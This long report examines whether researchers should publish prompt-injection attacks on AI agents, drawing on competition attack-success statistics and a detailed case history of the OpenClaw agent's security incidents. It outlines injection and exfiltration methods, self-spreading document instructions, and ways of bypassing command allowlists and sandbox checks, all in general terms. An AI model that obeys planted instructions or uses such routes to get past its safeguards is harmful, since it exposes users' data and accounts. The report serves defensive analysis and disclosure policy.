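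Michael Bargury, who later investigated the Cline release, argued in April 2025 that private reporting was the wrong response to most prompt injections. His essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, begins by describing how rival companies' security teams cooperate by sharing malware samples through some services and registering software flaws through others, such as CVE. Vendors treated prompt injection as a software flaw and asked researchers to report each successful attack privately, which implied that publishing one was irresponsible.

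Bargury objected that vendors cannot fix prompt injection. Blocking one injected prompt does little for users, because another often appears the same day, and calling the problem fixed gives defenders false confidence. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user, and the vendor decides how much that is. Bargury therefore regarded a successful injection as a demonstration of the vendor's design choice. Companies need to see such demonstrations to decide whether to accept the risk, and without public scrutiny vendors have little reason to hold back powerful features.

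Bargury's alternative was to treat injections like malware, an inherent risk of any general-purpose computer. Researchers who find a new malware sample share it, or a digital fingerprint of it, as soon as possible, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a fix. Bargury still saw a use for private reports when a vendor had made a risky choice without realising it. But he thought such a report should describe the agent's architecture, meaning what it reads and what it is allowed to do, rather than a single successful injection.

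Later work made the comparison more literal. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes attacks on language-model systems as a class of malware with seven stages, from initial access to the attacker's final goal. Håkon Måløy then found that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, copy them into other documents, much as a worm spreads. Microsoft had 144 days' private notice before Måløy published, but Willison reported that the whole class of attack still had no remedy by then. The delay kept the method from attackers who had not discovered it, but users spent those months unaware that a stranger's document could do this.

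The comparison is weaker for the information defenders share. A malware fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, which antivirus software can use to recognise the file but nobody can use to attack. Attackers can evade it by altering the file. A fingerprint of a planted text would be even easier to evade, since changing one word is enough. To help other defenders, a researcher would have to share the text itself, which anybody can paste into an email. Bargury's comparison is a good argument for announcing quickly that an attack exists, but a much weaker one for publishing its text.

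### The parts a vendor can repair

Vendors can't guarantee that a model will never obey planted text, but most attacks also need the agent to do something with what it has read. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, estimated that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the agent is allowed to do next. This is one experienced bug hunter's impression, not a count. His example is an assistant that summarises email. Planted text could make it leak the summary through the address of an image, in an email to the attacker, or in a request to the attacker's website. Even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, the vendor can load images only from trusted sites, ask the user before sending an email, and let the agent visit only web addresses that the user supplied.

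The OpenHands flaw that Rehberger published in the Month of AI Bugs also has two parts. All-Hands AI could not have guaranteed that the agent would ignore planted text, but it could have blocked the image request that leaked the data. A publication deadline can get a vendor to fix image loading sooner, but it cannot produce a model that never obeys planted text.

Repairs of this kind can have gaps. The email assistant Superhuman loaded images only from approved sites, much as Thacker recommends, but one of those sites was a Google domain that also hosts online forms. Planted text could make the assistant send the contents of emails to an attacker's form. Anthropic had restricted the web addresses that Claude could visit, but Ayush Paul showed that a malicious site could offer Claude a series of links and learn the user's name from the ones Claude followed. Both companies closed these gaps,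 according to Willison. Publishing the details afterwards was useful because other developers who rely on similar lists could check their own.

Asking users for approval is a weaker fix than it sounds. In a study that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the requests they were asked to approve, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer would have blocked 89% of such commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was defending its decision to make the reviewer the default, but people who approve requests all day probably do stop reading them.

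More dependable measures limit what can leave the system. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, restricts ChatGPT's outgoing network requests, which makes data harder to steal even if planted text misleads the model. Google similarly uses fixed rules outside the model to limit which addresses Gemini can contact because, as *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* explains, "no detector catches every injection attempt".

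Some agents have no comparable hole to close. Thacker described an agent that reads security logs and flags attacks. An attacker could plant text in the logs that makes the agent ignore a real attack. The only sure remedy is to have a person review every log, which defeats the purpose of the agent.

Thacker argued that the injection itself is usually not the flaw, but Miessler (2025) disagreed in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* He compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Everybody calls that a flaw, because the database treats data as commands. Programmers have a standard way to keep the two apart in a database, but not in a language model, and Miessler feared that people would stop looking for one if they accepted the problem as normal. He may be right to call prompt injection a vulnerability, but the important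 difference for disclosure is that users can be protected from a database flaw by installing an update, and prompt injection has no equivalent fix.

### Have agents become harder to hijack?

The lack of a complete fix would matter less if current models almost never obeyed planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large public competition that tested how often they do. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Across 41 scenarios, participants planted instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

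The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, so they had an easier task than most real attackers, but the rates also include beginners' clumsy attempts. Success rates also depend heavily on which attacks are used. When the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on another Gray Swan test, with "very strong" attacks, in which 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt and 63% within 100 attempts.

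More recent figures come from outside testers and from system cards, the safety documents developers publish with new models. VentureBeat reported the system card figures for Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison from the Opus 5 card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds its browser results. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure from OpenAI. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* covers Gray Swan's own public results, and *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) tests agents on office tasks.

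| Date (2026) | Who reported the result | Model and test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 attempts |
| July | Anthropic | Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test | 5.5% and 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| July | Anthropic | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test | 20.8% and 20.0% within 15 attempts |
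| July | Anthropic | Opus 5 in a web browser | None in 129 scenarios |
| August | Alice, a security company | Eight leading models on office tasks | Most of 147 scenarios, for every model |
| October | OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol | 2.87%, if the score counts single attacks |
| Late 2026 | Gray Swan | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% within 15 attacks |
| Late 2026 | Gray Swan | Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% within 15 attacks |

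The best closed models have become more resistant to prompt injection, and not only by their developers' own measurements. In the competition's rerun, the same set of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Gray Swan's later tests put Google's newest models slightly ahead of Anthropic's. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. But the improvement is uneven. By Anthropic's measurement, resistance barely changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Nvidia model, which anyone can download and run, failed almost every time.

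A test in which no attack succeeds can still leave risks undetected. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's automatic reviewer, and all 720 attempts failed. Even if those attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. Within weeks, Rehberger found a way to make Claude Code run malicious code, which he said worked 80% of the time. Claude unpacked a file from a website, then ran a program that loaded malicious code from that file. As a reader of Willison's blog post pointed out, this was not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never obeyed planted instructions. A test limited to prompt injections would therefore have missed the attack.

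Attack success also depends on the setting. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an OpenClaw agent running on Opus 4.6 and extract a secret, and about 6,000 attempts failed. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The testers also have a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic benefits from low success rates, and Alice benefits from high ones because it sells protection. *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, another security company, reports successful attacks on models from every provider.

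A low success rate can still mean many victims. A single attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time in Gray Swan's test. If an attacker emailed an equally effective attack to 10,000 people whose agents ran on that model, it would succeed against about 20 of the agents.

### Does publishing the text help attackers?

Disesdi Susanna Cox agrees with Bargury that nobody can patch these attacks but, unlike Bargury, concludes that publishing successful attack texts makes nobody safer. Cox's reasoning is that a defender who blocks 50,000 of them still leaves almost endless variations unblocked, while an attacker can take a single text and keep altering it. Miessler (2025) quotes and disputes Cox's essay in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*.

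The competition gives this argument some support. In the rerun, the 44 texts that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the texts that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Zou says in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition worked on other models. A text that defeats a well-protected agent may therefore be most dangerous to users of other agents, whose vendors never received the report.

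Miessler replied that competent attackers can already generate and improve such texts automatically. *GPT-Red* (2026) shows that this is possible, since OpenAI trained a model to find attacks in order to make its other models more resistant. But few criminals have OpenAI's resources. Competition participants needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Four of the five most widely effective templates each came from a single person. A published text can therefore save attackers a lot of work, especially against the best-defended models.

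Miessler also compared the dispute to the one over Metasploit, H.D. Moore's attack-testing toolkit, whose critics had likewise warned that it would help criminals. IBM acknowledges that attackers eventually adopt every such tool, but defenders also learn from them. Miessler thought that defences are worth having even if they stop only 50% to 90% of attacks, and that defenders need to know how attacks work to build them. This is a good argument for explaining a technique, but a less convincing one for publishing the exact text of an attack, since Nasr and colleagues found that training models on known texts did not protect them against new ones. Miessler said that he and other testers share techniques but keep private the texts that worked on their clients.

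Nasr and colleagues published examples of attack texts that had worked, along with their methods. They argued that without strong public tests, developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. But other developers can use the methods to test their own systems, and they don't need a text that works on an agent people are using to do so.

Dziemian and colleagues disclosed their attacks selectively. They published the test environment, gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to government AI institutes in the UK and the US. The only attacks they made public were 95 that had worked on Qwen but on no closed model. This protects customers of the large vendors but puts Qwen's users at risk. Because people run their own copies of Qwen, no vendor can update them all.

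### When vendors call it intended behaviour

Vendors sometimes reply that a report describes "expected behavior" or a "by-design risk", a response that The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026) criticises. They have a point if the report shows only that a model obeyed planted text, because their engineers then have nothing specific to fix. Even Miessler, who insists that prompt injection is a flaw, thinks bug bounty programmes may need researchers to demonstrate a particular harm.

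But labelling a flaw "prompt injection" can hide a part that the vendor could repair. The security company Mindgard reported that Cursor silently ran code when a user opened a folder of somebody else's code. According to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Cursor responded publicly only after Mindgard published the flaw, which was more than six months after Mindgard tried to report it privately, and then described security as a responsibility it shared with users. This is Mindgard's account, but Cursor could ask before running a stranger's code without any advance in language models. Thacker also complained that vendors reject reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even when each needs a different repair.

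A vendor that calls a behaviour intended also loses the main reason for an embargo, because there is no fix to wait for. Its customers need to know about the behaviour to decide whether to accept it. Yet Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for hijacking their agents and then kept quiet about the flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

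### What to publish, and when

Coordinated disclosure with a deadline works well when an attack depends on a part of the agent's architecture that the vendor can fix, such as unrestricted image loading. Publishing the details after the fix lets other developers look for the same flaw. If the vendor declines to change the architecture, the researcher has little reason to wait. They can publish what the agent reads, what an attacker could make it do and which permissions users should withdraw, without revealing the text of a working attack.

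Researchers should describe the class of attack publicly, in general terms, after a short private period that gives vendors time to look for something they can fix. No researcher can notify everyone who has built an agent, so a public description is the only way to reach most of them. Måløy, for example, could have warned Word users after a few weeks that documents from strangers might contain self-copying instructions, without publishing the instructions. Waiting longer would have been justified if Microsoft had been close to finishing a specific fix.

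The specific attack text should go only to the affected vendors and to trusted testers, who can confirm the finding if a vendor disputes it. Publishing the text becomes safer once it fails on the agents people currently use, but one failed attempt doesn't show that it has stopped working. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attack texts on the same models they had beaten, many failed the second time, even though nobody had fixed anything. Texts that work on models people run themselves may have to stay private indefinitely, because old copies remain in use. A text that attackers are already sending to many people is an exception, because publishing it tells few attackers anything new and lets companies search their email and logs for it.

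## What did OpenClaw's first users lose?

When researchers began to publish OpenClaw's flaws in early 2026, its users had to update it themselves. OpenClaw is the personal agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, and by the end of that week it was called OpenClaw.

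Users sent OpenClaw requests through chat apps and let it act in their accounts. According to *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a report by the security company depthfirst on one of the agent's flaws, users gave it anything from access to iMessage, WhatsApp and Slack to unrestricted control of their computers. OpenClaw kept the keys to these services in unencrypted files, so an attacker who took over the agent could also get into those accounts.

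Nobody knows how many people used OpenClaw. The University of Hong Kong's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* (2026) estimated 300,000 to 400,000 users by 3 February, based on about 377,000 downloads. The estimate is probably too high because downloads outnumber users, as with Cline.

### The one-click takeover

Users managed OpenClaw through a control page in their web browser, which stored a token that identified them as the owner. The page accepted a new server address from a link, connected to that server without asking and sent it the token. An attacker who got somebody to open a malicious web page could therefore collect the token, switch off the agent's approval prompts and run commands on that person's computer. The project's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), explains that keeping OpenClaw off the internet did not prevent this, because the attacker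 could reach it through the victim's own browser. The fix made the control page ask before connecting to a new address.

Two security companies, Ethiack and depthfirst, independently found this flaw, CVE-2026-25253. Ethiack found it with an AI tool it had built, as Branquinho (2026) describes in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, and depthfirst found it with an automated audit of the source code.

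| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January, 18:02 UTC | Ethiack reports the flaw privately |
| 28 January, 21:32 UTC | The developers add a fix to the public source code |
| 29 January | Ethiack publishes its account, with a link to complete attack code |
| 29 or 30 January | OpenClaw releases version 2026.1.29, which contains the fix |
| 1 February | depthfirst publishes its account, and the CVE entry appears |
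| 2 February | Belgium's national cybersecurity centre tells users to update |

Other accounts date the disclosure later. SecurityWeek dates it to depthfirst's post on 1 February, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) dates it to a SecurityWeek article on 3 February. But the official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), lists both depthfirst's post and Ethiack's, which is dated 29 January. The release date of the fix is also uncertain. SecurityWeek gives 29 January, and The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) gives 30 January. Either way, attackers got the code within about a day of the fix's release.

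The private report led to a fix in just over two days, but users had almost no time to install it before the attack code appeared, and there was no CVE entry to alert them until 1 February. Attackers could also have studied the fix in the public source code from the evening of 28 January. However, the attack had several steps, so the published code probably saved them more work than it would have with the Langflow flaw, which took a single web request to exploit. Ethiack could have announced the danger on 29 January and held back the code for a few weeks.

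Users had to update more than once. SecurityWeek reported that researchers soon found a way around the sandbox, the enclosure meant to keep the agent's commands away from the rest of the computer. Version 2026.1.30 fixed that flaw.

### Did attackers use the flaw?

On 3 February, CISA assessed that only a proof of concept existed, according to the GCVE record. The University of Toronto reported no confirmed widespread use of the flaw by 4 February. On 19 February, the tracking company VulnCheck added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25253*. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) reports that CISA had not added it to its own list by May, and that a standard forecasting score put the chance of attacks in the near future below 1%.

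VulnCheck's listing suggests that somebody used the flaw, but it does not show how many people were affected or what they lost. The lack of other reports is only weak evidence that there were few victims. Most honeypots wait for attackers to connect to them, so they would probably have missed an attack that began when a person opened a web page. An attacker with a stolen token would also have looked like the owner, so a victim might have noticed nothing until a stranger used one of their accounts.

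### Installations open to the internet

Attackers could reach some installations without any link or stolen token. Until 26 January, OpenClaw required no login unless the owner set one up. It also trusted any visitor who came through a reverse proxy, a server that passes on web traffic, because the connection seemed to come from the owner's machine. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, wrote about these installations on 25 January. Internet scans had found hundreds of them. Eight were completely open, and strangers could read months of private messages and copy access keys.

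*Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitated OpenClaw and received its first probes within minutes. Visitors tried to list the connected machines, read old conversations and copy access keys. All the traffic came from seven internet addresses, one of which sent 67% of it. Some commands could not have worked on OpenClaw, and Fogel and Cohen thought attackers had adapted them from an attack on another program. Other visitors knew OpenClaw's code well and asked for an outdated version of its connection method, apparently hoping to get around recent fixes.

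These attempts show that criminals were interested in OpenClaw before the CVE entry for the takeover flaw appeared, but not that anyone broke into a real installation. Fogel and Cohen's published results do not include a comparison with traffic from before 25 January, so it is unclear whether O'Reilly's article attracted the attackers. The article could have done harm by attracting them, but it also told owners about a danger they could remove by setting a password.

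### How many installations were exposed?

Several companies searched the internet for OpenClaw installations and got very different results. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted servers whose web page title matched that of OpenClaw's control page. VentureBeat reported a count by the security company Bitsight that covered two weeks, so it could include installations that had since gone offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* covers a scan by SecurityScorecard, another security company. MintMCP's *Every OpenClaw CVE Explained* (2026) mentions a separate study that counted servers that looked like OpenClaw. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) took its figures from Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected machines.

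| Count made by | Date (2026) | Installations found |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 |
| Bitsight | Two weeks early in the year | More than 30,000 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | 40,214, at 28,663 internet addresses |
| The study that MintMCP mentions | By 4 March | 42,665 candidates |
| Shodan | May | About 65,000 |
| ZoomEye | May | About 180,000 |

The highest figure in circulation, 245,000, is the sum of the last two rows. It must have counted many machines twice, because both search engines scan the same internet. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* treats the two numbers as a range, from 65,000 to 180,000. ZoomEye found almost three times as many installations as Shodan in the same month, so differences in method may matter as much as the passage of time, and the table shows little about how fast the number grew after January.

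"Exposed" means only that a stranger could reach the installation over the internet. Most of the exposed installations that Censys found required a token for access. SecurityScorecard judged that attackers could take over 12,812 of the 40,214 installations it found, or about 32%. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% were vulnerable in some way, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The two percentages may differ because they use different definitions or because they come from different days, when the count was still rising.

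SecurityScorecard also linked 549 installations, about 1.4% of the total, to "prior breach activity". The link doesn't show that attackers came in through OpenClaw, and the breaches may have happened before anyone installed it. Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless presented the figure as a sign that attackers were already getting in.

None of these counts measures how many people the takeover flaw put at risk. The attack also worked on computers that scans could not detect, which is where most users ran OpenClaw, according to depthfirst. But an exposed installation was safe from this attack if its owner had already updated.

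The scans give some evidence of how many users installed the fix. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that most of the installations SecurityScorecard found were running older versions, even though the fix was available. Owners who leave an agent open to the internet may also be slower than others to update it, so this result cannot be generalised to all users. A proper measure would need counts of the installed versions on several dates, including on private computers.

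### Malicious skills and impostors

Attackers could reach people who installed skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, without exploiting a flaw. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Koi examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Of these, 335 had instructions to install a supposedly necessary program that was actually Atomic Stealer, malware that steals data from Apple computers. SC Media's *OpenClaw agents targeted with 341 malicious ClawHub skills* says that others contained programs that recorded keystrokes or gave an attacker a way back into the computer.

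Adversa AI dates the uploads to 27–29 January and lists the passwords, cryptocurrency keys and other credentials that the attackers wanted. Trend Micro found skills that spread the same malware. ClawHub had removed them, but copies remained in its public code repository and on other websites. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks.

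These percentages describe the marketplace and do not show how many users were harmed. That depends on how many people installed each malicious skill, because a single popular one could have harmed thousands and many others may have harmed nobody. Download counts would not settle the matter either. On 28 January O'Reilly uploaded a harmless skill to demonstrate the danger and pushed its download counter above 4,000. People in seven countries installed it, so users evidently trusted skills from strangers, but the counter did not show how many people had installed it.

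There is some evidence that malicious skills ran on users' machines. *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* (Cardiet, 2026) notes that Google's threat researchers confirmed in May that packages disguised as skills had executed unauthorised code. The confirmation does not establish how many victims there were or how much they lost.

Publication probably did not cause these losses. The uploads had begun before O'Reilly published his demonstration, and Koi's warning described a campaign that had already taken place, so it gave the attackers no new information.

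Other criminals exploited the change of name. Adversa AI reports that they took over the abandoned Clawdbot accounts on X and GitHub within about ten seconds and promoted a fake cryptocurrency token. The token's market value reached $16 million and then fell almost to zero. Buyers may have lost less than that, because market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens, not the amount people paid. Somebody also published a fake Clawdbot extension for a popular code editor. The extension gave an attacker remote access to the user's computer, and Microsoft removed it.

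### The exposed Moltbook database

Moltbook was a social network where OpenClaw agents could post and exchange messages. Matt Schlicht, who ran it, had an AI write all its code. The site opened on 27 or 28 January with a database that anyone on the internet could read and change, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Wiz, one of the security companies that discovered the problem, reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the database contained 1.5 million access tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The tokens belonged to only about 17,000 people, who had registered 88 agents each on average. A stolen token let an attacker impersonate an agent on Moltbook, but did not by itself give control of the owner's computer. Some of the private messages were more dangerous because they contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could have used to run up charges.

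Because strangers could change existing posts, they could also have planted instructions for thousands of agents to read, an attack known as prompt injection. Wiz tested the weakness by changing one post and did not claim that anyone had used it for an attack.

Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Schlicht's team closed the last gap less than three hours later. Wiz published its findings after that. Because Moltbook was a hosted service, the findings no longer helped anyone get in, and Wiz used them to advise people to replace the keys they had shared in private messages. Wiz deleted the data it had copied. O'Reilly found the same weakness independently, and it is unknown whether anyone with worse intentions also found it.

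### Which losses did publication cause?

Sorting the events by cause separates the danger that publication could have increased from the others.

| Cause | What happened | What nobody has counted |
|---|---|---|
| The takeover flaw | Researchers demonstrated an attack, and VulnCheck later listed the flaw as exploited | Victims |
| Publication of that flaw | Attack code became public at about the same time as the fix | Attacks that used the code |
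| Malicious add-ons | Criminals uploaded hundreds of skills that stole data | People who installed them |
| Users' settings, and unsafe defaults | Tens of thousands of installations were reachable, and attackers probed a decoy | Successful break-ins |
| Moltbook's database | Tokens and private messages were open to anyone | Copies that strangers took |

Some losses involved no attacker. A developer named Benjamin De Kraker told his agent to check the time every half hour and spent $20 on Anthropic's service overnight, according to Adversa AI. Each check sent the model a long record of earlier activity and cost about 75 cents.

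The strongest evidence of harm concerns the malicious skills, because Google's researchers confirmed that such packages ran on users' machines. There is no public count of victims of the takeover flaw, so nobody can say how many people were harmed because it was published. The number could be zero, or it could be small enough to have escaped notice. If 300,000 people used OpenClaw and one in 10,000 opened a malicious page before updating, there would have been 30 victims.

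Some of those victims would have been harmed even if the flaw had not been published. Two companies independently found it within days using automated tools, and criminals could have done the same with similar tools. This is good evidence that a long embargo would have been risky. It is a weaker argument for publishing working code on 29 January, because many attackers could not have found the flaw themselves and needed the code.

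To estimate the effect of publication, investigators would need dated cases of attackers using stolen tokens. Thefts before 29 January would show that attackers had found the flaw themselves or learned of it through a leak. A sharp rise afterwards would suggest that publication had helped them, especially if the attacks closely resembled Ethiack's code. Investigators would also need to know when each victim updated, because an attacker who used a token after the victim installed the fix must have stolen it before the update or obtained it some other way.

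## Do early incidents lead to better defences?

Some security specialists expect OpenClaw's early troubles to benefit later users of agents. Zavodchik and Ganor (2026), researchers at the internet company Akamai, wrote in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw: Practical Lessons in Building Secure Agents* that the technology had "compressed years of security lessons into weeks". In Computer Weekly's *Zencoder CEO to developers*, Andrew Filev, head of the software company Zencoder, compared OpenClaw to a canary in a coal mine because other developers can learn from its failures.

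The argument is that early failures do limited damage because agents have few users at first, and those users entrust them with little. The failures attract attention, so companies build protective tools and standards bodies write rules. People who adopt agents later, when more is at stake, would therefore get safer ones.

OpenClaw does not fit the first step well, because any period when little was at stake was short. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that the project received more than 200,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, within weeks of its relaunch in January 2026. Stars don't measure how many people used OpenClaw, but many who installed it gave it access to their messages and control of their computers.

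The argument also depends on the assumption that the lessons come from incidents. Publishing a flaw before anyone has exploited it might attract the same attention without any victims. Early publication is most valuable if vendors react to a demonstration as they would to an attack. If they react only to losses, publishing early increases the danger without speeding up defences.

### The normalisation of deviance

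In December 2025 Johann Rehberger, who had run the Month of AI Bugs, argued that AI companies were drawing false confidence from uneventful use. Willison (2025) named his post *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* after Rehberger's essay, and credits the phrase "normalization of deviance" to Diane Vaughan. It describes how organisations that ignore a safety rule and get away with it come to regard the unsafe practice as normal, a habit partly blamed for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

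Rehberger saw the same habit in companies that let a model's output trigger important actions, although they know the output is unreliable. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, they mistake the lack of a successful attack for evidence of security, and become less careful or stop having a person check the agent's work.

Willison worried that people might not care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case in which it caused real economic harm. If his worry is justified, minor incidents will lead to few defences, and a long series of them may even persuade companies that agents' failures are tolerable.

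The Cline case is a partial counterexample, because the company rebuilt its release process after an attack that did little harm to users. OpenClaw is a larger test, because researchers published hundreds of its flaws while the known losses were still small or uncounted.

### OpenClaw's own account

In OpenClaw's own account, *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the project's founder, Peter Steinberger, wrote that GitHub showed 1,309 security advisories for it between 10 January and 30 April 2026, or nearly 12 a day. That figure includes reports the maintainers never published. They published 535 and closed 746 (57%) as invalid.

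Reports marked "critical" were invalid more often than the rest. The maintainers closed 95 of the 109 critical reports (87%) as invalid and published the other 14. Among the remaining 1,200 reports, about 54% were invalid.

Some of the rejected reports described intended behaviour, such as running commands. Others assumed that the attacker already had the owner's token. To deal with such reports, the maintainers wrote down whom OpenClaw trusts and which behaviour they consider normal. The share of invalid reports therefore depends partly on the maintainers' criteria, which some researchers might not share.

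Steinberger also listed what the project had changed. The developers moved functions out of OpenClaw's core into optional plugins, so a corrupted outside component has fewer ways to reach users. OpenClaw now handles passwords and keys through references, which keeps the secrets out of prompts and logs. Steinberger no longer handles releases alone, and automatic tests run on every proposed change. The maintainers also fixed flaws in the login, the sandbox and the approval prompts. On ClawHub, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues in a month.

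Steinberger wrote that far fewer reports were arriving because the developers had hardened the system. But researchers may also have lost interest, or the new rules may have discouraged invalid reports. Steinberger has an interest in presenting the project as safer. He also runs a team at OpenAI, which supports OpenClaw and gave it a tool for finding flaws.

### What outsiders found

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 OpenClaw advisories between 31 January and 15 April, which arrived in three waves.

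| Period (2026) | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

At the pace of the last period, the total would have reached about 550 by 30 April, close to Steinberger's 535. The slower pace after February also fits his claim that fewer reports were arriving. But the count excludes rejected reports, so it can't confirm that 746 reports were invalid.

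*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined 358 public issues with a security label on OpenClaw's GitHub page and found that only 180 described a concrete concern. Public issues differ from private advisories, so this support is indirect, but here too about half the reports contained little of use. The developers had closed 137 of the 180, which is only a rough measure of progress because a closed issue has not necessarily been fixed.

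The number of repairs may also overstate how much safer OpenClaw became. OpenClaw can check a command's text against a list of approved commands before running it. Suwansathit and colleagues found that attackers could get around the list by writing a forbidden command differently, for example by splitting it across two lines or abbreviating an option. Each variation led to another advisory and repair, but the underlying method stayed the same. They concluded that OpenClaw's many separate security checks let attackers combine flaws from different parts of the program, even when each repair works on its own. Their data end in April, so they do not show how much the smaller core has helped.

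In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether defenders can learn from earlier advisories. They studied 229 OpenClaw advisories and wrote rules that two code-scanning programs could use to look for similar mistakes. They then tested the rules on 217 advisories they collected after finishing the rules. The rules found 67% of the flaws in these advisories with one program and 75% with the other, compared with 22% and 14% for the programs' existing security rules.

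This is good evidence that published flaws contain reusable lessons. It also suggests that OpenClaw's developers had not fully applied those lessons, because most of the later flaws resembled earlier ones. The rules raise many false alarms on current code, so somebody must check the results by hand. Attackers could use the same rules to look for unfixed flaws.

### Which defences did incidents prompt?

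Several defensive tools and standards for agents appeared in the first half of 2026, but those that followed an incident were not necessarily responses to it.

| Date (2026) | Defence | Link to OpenClaw's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | ClawHub starts scanning skills | Strong: researchers had just found hundreds of malicious skills |
| By 18 February | OWASP's list of the ten main risks of agents | Probably none |
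| February | NIST announces an initiative on standards for agents | None stated |
| 16 March | NVIDIA releases NemoClaw and OpenShell | Partial: NVIDIA mentioned security among other concerns |
| 1 June | NVIDIA starts helping to screen ClawHub's skills | Plausible: malicious skills were still getting through |

Marketplace scanning is the defence most clearly prompted by early security findings. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* dates Koi's audit of ClawHub to 1 February. According to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, OpenClaw announced six days later that VirusTotal, an existing malware-scanning service, would check every skill. Unit 42 confirms that the early findings led to the partnership.

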